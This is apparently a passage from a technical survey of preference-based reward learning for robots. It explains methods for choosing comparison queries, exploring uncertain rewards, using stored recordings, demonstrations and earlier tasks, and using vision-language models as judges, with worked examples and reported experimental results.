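Volume removal gives all four questions the same score. Variance ranks them correctly, but in other cases it can give two questions the same score even though one is more informative. If half the candidates predict 1 and half predict 0.6, the variance is 0.04 and the answer provides 0.24 bits of information on average. If half predict 0.7 and half predict 0.3, the variance is also 0.04, but the answer provides only 0.12 bits.

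For the plate, asking people to choose between 2 and 8 metres per second would be much better than asking them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, both questions divide the range at 5 metres per second, but most people could easily answer the first.

The program picks each question without planning the ones after it, because finding the best whole sequence takes too much computation. Bıyık and colleagues show that if the program chooses from a finite set of questions and computes the information gain accurately, asking ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best sequence contains yields at least 1 − ε of that sequence's information. For example, asking three times as many questions yields at least 95% of it.

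The program can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when the penalty exceeds the gain for every question. The penalty could represent the person's time. A question can't be expected to yield more information later, so waiting doesn't help. Setting the penalty is difficult because someone has to decide how many bits of information about a robot's reward justify a few seconds of a person's attention.

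### What people made of the questions

Bıyık and colleagues first compared volume removal and information gain using simulated teachers whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry model, with 100 random sets of weights on each of four tasks. The program learned the weights faster with information gain on every task. The teachers also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random questions.

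Letting teachers answer "about equal" narrowed the gap between the two methods. With this third answer available, showing the same clip twice no longer scores highest under volume removal. Simulated teachers also gave fewer wrong answers when they could declare a tie.

The researchers then recruited 15 people to answer questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and 12 people to answer questions about a physical Fetch robot, a mobile base with an arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. After each answer, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose.

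People found the information-gain questions significantly easier than the volume-removal questions on all three tasks. Volume removal produced more pairs that participants said they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot. On those two tasks, participants also watched the best trajectory under each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain. The researchers skipped this comparison for the Fetch robot because planning its trajectories would have taken too long.

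The study shows that information gain suits people better than volume removal does, but it included no random questions, so it doesn't show that information gain beats picking questions at random. In the mini-golf experiment with people, carefully chosen questions led to better predictions than random ones. Both experiments used reward models with only a few features.

Participants also began by ranking the features by importance, to make their answers more consistent. A new owner of a household robot might be less sure what they want than they were. Information gain depends on a model of how people make mistakes, so if that model is wrong, the program may ask questions that are harder to answer than it predicts.

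### Asking in batches

A person answers each question in a few seconds, but the program can take much longer to choose it. After every answer, the program has to update its distribution over the weights and search for the best new pair of trajectories. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured between 79 and 189 seconds per question on five simulated tasks. At 79 seconds per question, a person who answers 150 questions about a simulated car waits a total of 3.3 hours.

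Bıyık and Sadigh reduced the wait by choosing ten questions at a time. The computer took about 4 to 6 seconds to choose each question, so 150 questions about the car need 14 minutes of computing. Several people with similar preferences can also answer a batch in parallel. But the program has to choose the tenth question without using the answers to the first nine.

The ten highest-scoring questions make a poor batch because they are often nearly the same. If the best question is about speed, the next nine probably are too, and the first answer makes most of them redundant. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore started with the 200 highest-scoring questions and tried several ways of picking ten that differ from each other. In *successive elimination*, the program finds the two most similar questions, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

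In a simple test system with a simulated teacher that made errors, choosing questions one at a time required the fewest questions. Successive elimination came second on average and required significantly fewer than taking the ten highest-scoring questions. Results were less consistent on the other tasks, where the simulated teacher made no errors. Choosing one at a time did badly for a lunar lander and the tossing robot, possibly because the search got stuck on poor questions.

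The timings probably exaggerate the advantage of batches. The batch methods chose from 500,000 pairs of trajectories generated beforehand, while the one-at-a-time method searched all possible trajectories. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this bias but argue that updating the distribution after every answer would still be slow.

They also asked ten people 150 questions about driving and tossing. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. Eight of the ten had similar driving preferences. One of the other two preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other accepted some near misses to keep up speed. This study had no comparison group, so it shows only that the method works with real people.

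In their 2024 journal paper, Biyik and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain and successive elimination with a *determinantal point process*, which picks batches at random but favours varied ones. In a standard process of this kind, two questions with quality scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s appear together with probability proportional to

$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-s^2)$$

Two identical questions have a similarity of 1 and never appear together. Biyik and colleagues report that this worked better than their earlier methods.

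Batches are less of a compromise when the policy is learning at the same time. PEBBLE already collects its labels in sessions of dozens of comparisons, because the robot needs time to train between sessions.

### Neural networks and the case for random questions

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared disagreement sampling with random queries and found that disagreement sampling made performance worse on some tasks. A simulated teacher answered the queries, and the researchers ran each robot task five times and each video game three times. They called disagreement sampling a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate the expected value of each answer.

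Estimating that value takes many candidate reward models, which is expensive with neural networks because each network in an ensemble has to train separately. In *PreferenceEKF*, a method that Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, introduced, the program trains one network and keeps track of its uncertainty in a much smaller space. The network's weights θ depend on a short list of numbers z:

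$$\theta=Az+\theta_*$$

θ* is a starting set of weights, and the matrix A fixes the directions in which the weights can move from there. To find these directions, the program trains the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and records how its weights change. With more than 200 numbers in z, randomly chosen directions worked about as well.

For a network with two layers of 64 units, Zhou and Biyik used 200 numbers. The program uses a table of 40,000 entries to store how uncertain each number is and how the uncertainties are related. A table for just the 4,096 weights between the two layers would need almost 17 million entries.

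The program updates z with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers also use to track a vehicle's position from noisy measurements. If ŷ is the predicted probability of an answer, and y is 1 if the person gives that answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate changes by

$$z_{\text{new}}=z+K(y-\hat y)$$

An unexpected answer therefore causes a larger correction, as it does with the cross-entropy loss. K is larger for numbers that are still uncertain. The program can discard each answer after using it, while the other methods in the comparison retrain on all the answers so far. The program can then draw 100 candidate networks from the distribution over z and calculate the information gain of each possible query.

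Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks with 60 queries each. The simulated teacher gave the wrong answer about 5% to 15% of the time. The method ran about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks and predicted new comparisons better.

However, choosing the queries gave PreferenceEKF only a small advantage over random queries, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The ensemble clearly benefited from chosen queries, but PreferenceEKF with random queries did at least as well as the ensemble with chosen ones. In this experiment, therefore, improving how the reward model learned from answers helped more than improving the questions.

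The scoring rule also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik chose queries by disagreement instead of information gain, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random queries. The same happened when they chose queries by how uncertain the average prediction was, a rule with the same weakness as volume removal.

Zhou and Biyik also tested the five methods on human comparisons that Yuan and colleagues had collected from crowd workers. None of the methods did better with chosen queries than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a single reward model can't represent. The workers may also have made mistakes that didn't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The test gives little reason to expect that an advantage found with a simulated teacher will carry over to crowd workers.

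When Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train policies on fixed recordings, the policies performed similarly across all the methods, even though some reward models predicted comparisons much better than others.

### Questions about behaviour the policy has left behind

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives one reason why a better reward model may not produce a better policy. An informative query can concern states that the current policy no longer visits. The answer then makes the reward model more accurate on average over the stored recordings, but does little to improve the robot's current behaviour.

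Suppose a robot has learned to reach for a drawer handle, but its recordings still contain hours of early flailing. The reward models may disagree strongly about which kind of flailing is worse, and a program that samples by disagreement will ask people about it. The answer will help little, because the robot no longer flails and now has to learn how hard to pull.

Even randomly chosen queries increasingly show old behaviour as recordings accumulate. If only the newest 10 of 100 equally long runs come from the current policy, two randomly chosen segments have a 1% chance of both coming from it.

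Hu and colleagues draw queries only from the most recent runs and call these *near-on-policy* queries. They also take part of each training batch from recent experience and the rest from the whole replay buffer, so the policy trains more on the states that people have just judged. They report that these two changes, which take only a few lines of code, substantially reduced the comparisons and robot experience needed on simulated tasks. The benchmark comparisons used a simulated teacher.

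Daniel and colleagues had a similar aim in 2015, when their grasping program requested a rating only if it predicted that the rating would change the policy. Near-on-policy queries also focus on behaviour that is relevant now, but they take much less computation because the program doesn't have to predict the next policy.

However, labels from recent runs cover only a narrow range of behaviour. McKinney's experiments suggest that a reward model fitted mostly to skilled behaviour may work poorly for training a new policy from scratch. Near-on-policy queries also fail to correct the reward model where it underrates states, because the policy avoids those states.

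### Exploring where the reward is uncertain

To get labels for underrated states, the robot has to visit them. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) encouraged this with a method called RUNE, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward:

$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_r(s,a)$$

The average r̄ and standard deviation σ_r come from an ensemble of reward models, and β sets the size of the bonus. PEBBLE's first phase of exploration rewards any unfamiliar state, while RUNE rewards states whose predicted reward is uncertain.

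In the stiff-drawer example, the robot never tried lifting the drawer slightly because the reward model gave lifting −1 and steady pushing 1. Suppose the standard deviation across the networks is 2.5 for lifting and 0.1 for pushing. With β set to 1, lifting scores 1.5 and pushing 1.1, so the robot tries lifting. A person can then see a clip of it and correct the mistake. If all the networks agree on −1 for lifting, its bonus is zero and the robot keeps pushing.

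Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, apply the same idea to planning. The robot learns a model of how its actions change the world, imagines many sequences of actions and scores each one by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\bar r_t+\lambda_r\sigma_{r,t}+\lambda_d\sigma_{d,t}\big)+\gamma^H\big(\bar q_H+\lambda_q\sigma_{q,H}\big)$$

The score increases with uncertainty about the reward (σ_r), what will happen next (σ_d), and the value q of everything after the last imagined step H. The program adjusts the three λ weights during training. The robot takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. When the allotted comparisons run out, the robot stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

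UBP2 chooses queries by searching all the stored recordings for pairs whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain. Like near-on-policy queries, this avoids using labels on behaviour that the robot is unlikely to repeat, but it can use old recordings if they look promising.

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated arm tasks with a simulated teacher. The table gives success averaged over all of training, so learning early raises a method's score.

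| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without the bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without the bonus for value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Without the bonus for uncertainty about what happens next | 69.8% |
| Without its rule for choosing queries | 69.3% |
| Planning with none of these | 62.6% |
| RUNE | 60.8% |

UBP2's bonus for reward uncertainty, the part it shares with RUNE, made almost no difference on average. Without it, success at opening a door rose from 71% to 85%, while success at opening a drawer fell from 78% to 68%. The choice of queries and the bonus for uncertainty about what happens next mattered more. These tests used only five runs per task, and results varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

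UBP2 also differs from RUNE in several ways that affect the comparison. It plans ahead with a learned model, which RUNE does not do, and Nabail and colleagues tuned the planning horizon separately for each task. Planning without any of the uncertainty terms already did slightly better than RUNE, so the gap of 15 percentage points is weak evidence that exploring uncertain rewards helps.

None of these tests involved a physical robot. A simulated robot can safely try behaviour whose reward is uncertain, but in a real kitchen, a bonus for doing so could lead a robot to pour boiling water from a new height and cause damage before anyone has labelled the clip.

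### Asking about imagined behaviour

A program can also show people behaviour that the robot has never performed, but this requires an accurate simulator. In 2017, for example, Sadigh and colleagues generated pairs of trajectories in a driving simulator.

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with models learned from earlier recordings. One model generates starting states and another predicts what happens after each action. Their method, ReQueST, searches for imagined trajectories that would be useful to ask about, and a person labels them with rewards. The policy doesn't control the robot while they train the reward model.

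The method looks for four kinds of trajectory:

- those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees
- those with high predicted reward
- those with low predicted reward
- those unlike anything the person has labelled

Searching for trajectories with high predicted reward can reveal reward exploitation before the robot acts on it. The drawer robot's reward model scored hard shoving at a jammed drawer too highly, so this search could have produced a clip of that behaviour. A person could then have given the clip a low rating before the robot pushed against a real drawer.

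Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing video game. Its reward models outperformed those from earlier methods when the agent started in new situations, and they learned to recognise unsafe states without the agent entering them during reward learning. The users in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show how well people can judge imagined clips, which may be blurred or physically impossible.

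The imagined clips are only as accurate as the model that predicts what happens next. If the recordings contain no jammed drawers, the model may predict that a hard push always opens the drawer. The person then sees a clip of a drawer opening and approves it, and the reward model learns nothing about what the robot should do when the drawer sticks.

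## Using recordings, demonstrations and machine judges to save labels

A recording of a real robot handling a drawer shows how the drawer behaved, and laboratories often have thousands of recordings left over from other work. People can also demonstrate a task, a program can reuse comparisons from earlier tasks, and networks trained on images and text can answer some queries in place of a person. These methods can all reduce the number of labels a new task needs, but each leaves some states without reliable labels.

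### Sketching rewards for stored recordings

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) recorded everything their robot arm did, whether a person, a trained policy or a script of random movements controlled it. For each new task, people labelled a few of these recordings, and a reward model scored all the others.

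People labeled each video by drawing a curve between 0 and 1 as they moved through it, showing how close the robot was to completing the task. They used a band at the top of that range for frames in which the robot had succeeded. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way. Unlike a single label for the whole recording, the curve also shows when the robot made progress.

People agreed about which frames within a recording were better, but they used the scale differently. Cabi and colleagues therefore fitted the model mainly to the order of the frames. If the sketch puts frame q more than 0.2 above frame t from the same recording, the loss is

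$$L_{\text{rank}}=\max\{0,\ \hat r(x_t)-\hat r(x_q)+0.1\}$$

The loss is zero once the model scores the better frame at least 0.1 higher. If the model predicts 0.40 for frame t and 0.45 for frame q, the order is right but the gap is too small, so the loss is 0.05. This loss compares only frames from the same recording, so a second loss deals with success. It requires frames that a person sketched above 0.85 to score at least 0.9, and frames sketched below 0.85 to score at most 0.7.

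| Task | Recordings sketched | Recordings stored | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a green block | 894 | 37,900 | 80% |
| Stack the green block on a red one | 1,201 | 37,900 | 60% |
| Lift a cloth | 585 | 36,500 | 74% |

People sketched between 1.6% and 3.2% of the recordings. Each recording lasted up to 200 frames, so the 894 sketches for lifting cover at most 178,800 frames. If a person sketched 300 frames a minute, that many would take about 10 hours, and all 7 million stored frames would take 389 hours. The success rates for the blocks were measured from ten starting positions with familiar shapes. With green objects that the robot had never handled, success fell to 50% for lifting and 40% for stacking.

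Recordings from other tasks were essential. Cabi and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and trained a policy only on the recordings of lifting. It failed completely in all three test conditions, while the policy trained on all the recordings succeeded in 80%, 80% and 50% of attempts. Leaving out only the random movements reduced success with new objects from 50% to 20%, a difference of three attempts in ten that could be chance. The complete failure without the other tasks' recordings is hard to explain by chance.

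A large store of recordings didn't remove the need for labels on new behaviour. In early rounds, policies often exploited what Cabi and colleagues call "delusions", where the reward model gave high scores to unwanted behaviour. People then sketched rewards for some of the recordings that showed the problem, and the researchers refitted the model and trained a new policy. This usually took two or three rounds per task.

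Sketching also only works for tasks in which a person can see progress from moment to moment. Cabi and colleagues point out that it would be hard to sketch walking, which repeats the same movements, or a task in which speed matters.

For a narrower task, the researchers collected reward sketches while the robot practised instead of using the stored recordings. The arm had to insert a USB key, starting within a few centimetres of the port. People drew sketches for 100 demonstrations at the start and for about 65 more recordings during training. Average success over three repetitions passed 80% within eight hours.

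### Pessimism

The block and cloth policies learned entirely from recordings, without practising on the robot, which is called *offline reinforcement learning*. This saves wear on the robot, but the policy can't try an action to check its predicted reward. If the reward model overrates an action that no recording contains, nothing corrects the mistake before the policy controls a real arm.

*Pessimism* deals with this by treating uncertain behaviour as if it were bad. One version subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted reward, where RUNE added it to encourage exploration:

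$$r_{\text{low}}(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)-\beta\,\sigma_r(s,a)$$

In the example of the three grasps, people compared A with B 9,999 times and A with C once. Suppose the model gives A a reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and C a reward of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Ordinary training picks C because its reward is higher. With β set to 1, subtracting the standard deviation from each reward gives A 0.98 and C 0, so the robot keeps using A.

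Pessimism also simplifies the regret bound. Suppose J_low is an estimate that never exceeds a policy's true return J, and π̂ is the policy with the highest J_low. Then J(π̂) is at least J_low(π̂), which is at least J_low(π*), and so

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)-J_{\text{low}}(\pi^*)$$

The term for how much the model overestimates the trained policy has disappeared, so the data now only have to cover the best policy well, not every policy that training might produce.

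Other algorithms penalise or rule out actions that are rare in the recordings. This keeps the policy near recorded behaviour without an estimate of the reward's uncertainty, but it doesn't keep the policy near *labelled* behaviour. When people have sketched rewards for 2% of the recordings, a policy can stay within what the robot has done before and still rely on the model's predicted rewards for unlabelled recordings.

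The bound also holds only if J_low is low enough. If every network in an ensemble gives the jammed drawer the same wrong reward, the standard deviation is zero and pessimism changes nothing. Tien's penalty for straying from the recordings also failed in practice, because the policy exploited it. A pessimistic robot that has only pushed a stiff drawer has even less reason to try lifting it.

### Comparisons of recorded behaviour

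Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, also took their queries from recordings. They pick pairs of recorded segments on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees and collect comparisons of those pairs. They then score every recorded step with the fitted model and train a policy offline. In a small simulated maze, a policy learned from 15 comparisons by a simulated teacher performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. In a larger maze, 15 comparisons gave 86% of the performance of a policy trained on the true reward, or 72% when the pairs were chosen at random.

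The policy can combine pieces of different recordings into behaviour that none of them shows in full. One of the researchers taught a simulated robot to circle an open area anticlockwise, although the recordings showed it only travelling between random points. A cart learned from 1,000 recordings of random movement to keep a pole balanced for an average of 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings. Six recruited participants also taught the robot to circle, after answering 100 randomly chosen queries each.

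These results depend on recordings that contain all the necessary pieces. The robot had already travelled along every side of the area in both directions, so it needed a reward only to choose which pieces to join. If it had never entered one corner, it could not have learned what happens there from answers about the other three.

Shin and colleagues also found a serious problem with how researchers test such methods. They took 17 standard sets of recordings and replaced the true reward at every step with a constant, either zero or the average reward. Then they trained policies as usual. The table shows the results for five of the sets, where higher scores are better.

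| Recordings | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, medium skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 |
| Larger maze, random goals | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Merging traffic, random control | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 |

On many of the running and hopping sets, policies trained with an uninformative reward did about as well as those trained with the true one. Only five of the 17 sets reached the researchers' threshold for a significant loss of performance. With zero reward everywhere, the algorithm they used imitates the recordings, which works well if the recordings come from a skilled robot. When the recordings are random or serve many purposes, as in the maze, an informative reward is needed to select which behaviour to keep.

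A method that reports good results from a few comparisons on skilled recordings may therefore have needed no comparisons. Researchers can check this with little extra work by training one more policy on a constant reward. Any study of offline preference learning that omits this baseline, or uses only skilled recordings, is weak evidence about whether its labels helped.

### Learning the features before asking

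Recordings can also reduce the number of labels by showing how the robot moves from one state to another. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to predict these movements before anyone answers a query. For each state and action, the program learns how much time the robot will later spend in every other state, with later visits counting less. Multiplying these weighted times by the states' rewards and adding up the results gives the expected return, so the program has already done much of the work of finding a policy when someone supplies a reward.

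A full table of visits would be far too large, so the program compresses it into two vectors, F and B:

$$M(s,a,s',a')\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a')$$

M is the discounted number of visits to (s′, a′) after starting from (s, a), and z is a list of numbers that specifies the task. The reward is then a weighted sum of the entries in B:

$$\hat r(s,a)=B(s,a)\cdot\psi$$

This reward has the same linear form as the one Sadigh's driving program learned, but its features are derived from recordings instead of supplied by a designer. With the usual constraint on B, the weights ψ equal the task vector z, so the comparisons only have to determine z, which typically has a few hundred numbers. Yang and colleagues describe their method as doing without a reward model, though z clearly serves as one. They also adjust F and B while fitting the comparisons, because features learned without regard to the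 task may not suit it.

They tested the method on 16 simulated tasks, using recordings of robots that had explored without a task. With 2,000 comparisons from a simulated teacher, its average score was 763 on the four tasks with the two-legged Walker, while the best of five earlier methods averaged 254. On four tasks with a four-legged robot, it averaged 847, compared with 631 for the best earlier method. Reducing the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance on the four-legged robot by only about 10%.

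The results were less striking when real people made the comparisons. On three sets of recordings of a simulated hand or arm, the new method scored 70, 89 and 71, and the best competitor on each scored 76, 75 and 70. The spread between runs was around ten points, so these scores show that the method works with human labels but don't show that it needs fewer of them.

In one simulated task, a point had to move to one of four corners, and the method scored 927 for the top left corner but only 6 for the bottom right. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the recordings, in which the point had seldom visited the bottom right corner. Five other methods received 10,000 true rewards in place of comparisons, and the best scored only 236 for that corner. More or better labels on the same recordings would probably not have helped much, because the method needed new recordings of the point visiting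 that corner.

### Labels that the reward model gives itself

Most recorded segments never get a human label, but the reward model's own predictions can label some of them. This is *semi-supervised learning*, which Jongjin Park and colleagues applied to preferences in a 2022 method called SURF. The reward model predicts which segment in an unlabelled pair a person would prefer. If the prediction's confidence is above a threshold, SURF trains on it as if it were a human label. SURF also shortens and shifts the clips that people have compared, assuming that losing a few frames rarely changes which clip they prefer.

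Labels that a reward model generates itself can make a roughly correct model more consistent across similar clips. They contain no new information about what the person wants, so they can also make a mistake worse. For example, a model might score drawer opening by 0.5a + 0.5b, where a is how far the drawer moves and b is how hard the robot pushes. It gives a reward of 4 to a push of 8 on a jammed drawer and 1 to a gentle push that works. From this difference, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.953 that a person prefers the hard push. If the confidence threshold is 0.95, the program records that preference as a label and trains on it, although the true reward for the hard push is −8.

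A higher threshold would exclude this pair, but a push of 12 would still pass it. The reward model is most confident about extreme states where an extrapolated pattern gives a large difference in predicted reward. SURF therefore saves labels mainly within the range of behaviour that people have already judged.

### Demonstrations of rarely visited states

An untrained robot may never reach a state that matters, and none of the methods described so far can make it do so. A person controlling the robot can take it there directly. Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons in their nine video games. They first trained the policy to imitate an expert player, so the first clips people compared came from a policy that could already make some progress in the game. They also kept the demonstrations in the replay buffer throughout training.

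Adding demonstrations to comparisons made a large difference in four games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone had achieved nothing. In Qbert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. Using only a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, still improved performance significantly. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations usually halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. However, these results come from games rather than robots, and a simulated teacher answered most of the queries.

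Demonstrations can also supply comparisons directly. The program paired each early clip of the agent with a clip from the expert and recorded the expert's as better. If people made 500 initial comparisons, which involve 1,000 clips, the program gained another 1,000 comparisons without further human labeling. These automatic labels are wrong whenever the agent does better than the expert. They improved results in the three games where exploration was hardest but worsened them in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy of sending the ball behind the wall of blocks.

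People also tried to guide exploration with their comparisons by preferring clips in which the agent headed in a promising direction, but the agent learned to repeat the rewarded movement without getting anywhere. A demonstration avoids this problem because it shows the whole route, not just the first few steps.

Good demonstrations are harder to get from a robot arm than from a game controller. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, therefore used demonstrations only for a rough first estimate. Their method, DemPref, assumes a linear reward with weights w over features Φ. A demonstration ξ makes some weights more probable than others:

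$$P(w\mid\xi)\ \propto\ e^{\beta\,w\cdot\Phi(\xi)}$$

The parameter β describes how skilled the demonstrator is. Suppose β is 1, and a demonstration has a return of 2 under one set of weights and 1 under another. The first set then becomes e (about 2.7) times as probable as the second. The program starts from this estimate when it asks for comparisons, and concentrates on the weights that remain plausible.

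In simulation, one demonstration and 10 queries gave as good an estimate of the weights as 20 to 35 queries without a demonstration, depending on the task. But on a simulated Fetch arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, probably because the arm is hard to control and the demonstrations were poor. In the example above, three similar demonstrations would raise the odds from 2.7 to 1 to about 20 to 1. If the demonstrator was clumsy in the same way each time, the program would assign those odds to the wrong weights, and correcting the estimate would take more comparisons.

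Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach a physical Fetch robot to reach a target while keeping its arm low and avoiding a block. Each person trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred training with comparisons and the robot that resulted, though they didn't find this method easier. Some complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each query.

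With demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't reach towards the target. The fitted reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one test the block stood closer to the robot than it had during training. The study doesn't show that the demonstration saved any queries with real people, because nobody trained the robot with comparisons alone. It does show that a few comparisons can prevent mistakes that remain after several demonstrations.

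Comparisons help because demonstrations usually follow one successful route, so they show little about what to do after a slip or which of two failures is worse. Demonstrations make important states easier to reach, but people still have to judge what the trained robot does around those states.

### Comparisons from earlier tasks

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers shouldn't need to start from nothing with a door. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks so that it could adapt to a new one quickly. They used *meta-learning*, which looks for starting weights ψ that need only a small correction for each task:

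$$\min_{\psi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L_i(\psi)\big)$$

L_i is the preference loss on task i. The expression in the brackets is the set of weights after one correction of size α, so the starting weights count as good if the model fits well *after* training on some answers. If the tasks have an arm reach for different targets, no single reward model can fit all the answers, but a model that already measures the distance to a target needs only a few answers to locate a new one.

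Each time people give more answers on the new task, the program resets its weights to ψ and adapts them again using all the answers so far. Continuing from the latest weights gave worse results.

Hejna and Sadigh trained the model on ten simulated arm tasks and tested it on six others. They allowed a twentieth of the largest number of comparisons that PEBBLE had used. For opening a drawer, that was 1,250 instead of 25,000. The robot still succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few comparisons.

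The twentyfold saving counts only labels for the new task, which came from a simulated teacher. It leaves out the comparisons for the ten earlier tasks, which the program generated from hand-written rewards. Excluding them makes sense for a company whose robots already perform many tasks, but someone with one robot and one task would have to create the earlier data first. Even 1,250 comparisons would take White's novices more than two hours.

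In separate tests, people gave the answers for four simulated tasks. They were able to train a robot to close a window, which PEBBLE failed to learn at all from human answers. People often saw no difference within the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most, so Hejna and Sadigh let them skip pairs and added more random ones. On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation pushed a block to an average of 19 and 6 centimetres from two targets, compared with 28 and 17 for PEBBLE.

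Earlier tasks can also mislead the reward model. When people taught the robot to close a door, a robot trained with PEBBLE made good progress by slamming its arm into the door, while the pretrained reward model encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, which made the task harder than necessary. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to work better on a task very different from the earlier ones. The earlier comparisons cover a new task only where it resembles the earlier tasks, and the program can't easily measure that resemblance in advance.

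### Machine judges

A network trained on images and text can judge a robot's behaviour without any comparisons from people. The cheapest kind turns a sentence and an image into two vectors that point in similar directions when the sentence describes the image. The reward for a camera image o and a task description l is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$r(o)=\frac{F_L(l)\cdot F_I(o)}{\lVert F_L(l)\rVert\,\lVert F_I(o)\rVert}$$

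When a vision-language model scores images against the instruction "open the door", an image of an open door should score higher than an image of a closed one. These scores are fast to compute, but Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* that they are often too coarse for handling objects. For example, a gripper one centimetre from a handle can look almost the same as a gripper holding it.

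A large vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, is more accurate. RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, gives such a model a task description and pairs of images, and has it pick the image in each pair that is closer to the goal. The method then trains a reward model on these choices as if a person had made them. This removes the human labels, but Ghosh and colleagues note that the large model is slow and each query costs money.

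The paper's own method, ROVED, uses the cheaper network for most comparisons and a more expensive judge for the rest. The network compares two segments by adding up its scores for the images in each. The program then measures how much this answer disagrees with the reward model as −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the chosen segment. This is the same quantity as the cross-entropy loss.

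| Reward model's probability for the cheap network's choice | Disagreement | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | Keeps the answer |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | May send the pair to the costlier judge |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | Reverses the answer |

The table assumes thresholds of 0.7 and 3 for illustration. In ROVED, the lower threshold changes during training, and the program accepts more of the network's answers at the start. The more expensive judge's answers train both the reward model and two small layers added to the network, so that the network makes fewer mistakes on later pairs.

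On simulated arm tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer queries to the costlier judge. It also did better than SURF with the same number of queries. When they adapted the cheap network to one task and then reused it on related tasks, the total saving rose to between 75% and 90%.

Those percentages don't translate directly into human time, because Ghosh and colleagues define the costlier judge as either a person or a large vision-language model. If the judge is a model, an 80% reduction saves only computing costs.

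The next step would be a general-purpose reward model, which would score videos of many robots on many tasks given only a written instruction. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes some networks that score new tasks without further training and others that researchers first adapt to a particular field. Torne's reward model is the second kind, because it started from a general vision-language model but still needed a few hundred pairs of recordings per task.

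A general-purpose model is useful for a new robot only if it works with arms, camera positions and objects that were not in its training data. Its accuracy on stored videos would be a poor guide to this, as it was for the spinning arm. A better test would use clips from policies trained on the model's own scores.

### Does a cheap judge solve coverage?

A machine judge that costs almost nothing can label every clip the policy produces, so its labels can cover the states the policy visits. In the example of the arm and the glass, the reward model fitted to people's labels had an average error of 1 under the trained policy. If a machine judge labels all of that policy's behaviour with an average error of 0.2, its labels are more useful for training the robot than the few human ones, even though each human label is more accurate.

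The judge's average error can grow when the policy trains on its labels. An average error of 0.2 could mean that the judge is right about 95% of the steps and overrates the other 5% by 4. Perhaps the gripper hides the glass from the camera in those steps, so the images don't show that it has tipped over. Training then pushes the arm towards movements that hide the glass, and the average error rises towards 4. The coverage ratio still looks excellent because these steps all have labels, even though the labels are wrong.

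When a person rates the clips, such behaviour soon appears in them and gets a low rating. A machine judge that makes the same mistake each time will approve it in every round. Random mistakes would average out over many answers, but if a judge always picks the worse of two clips in one situation, a large number of answers trains the reward model to predict the wrong preference with near certainty.

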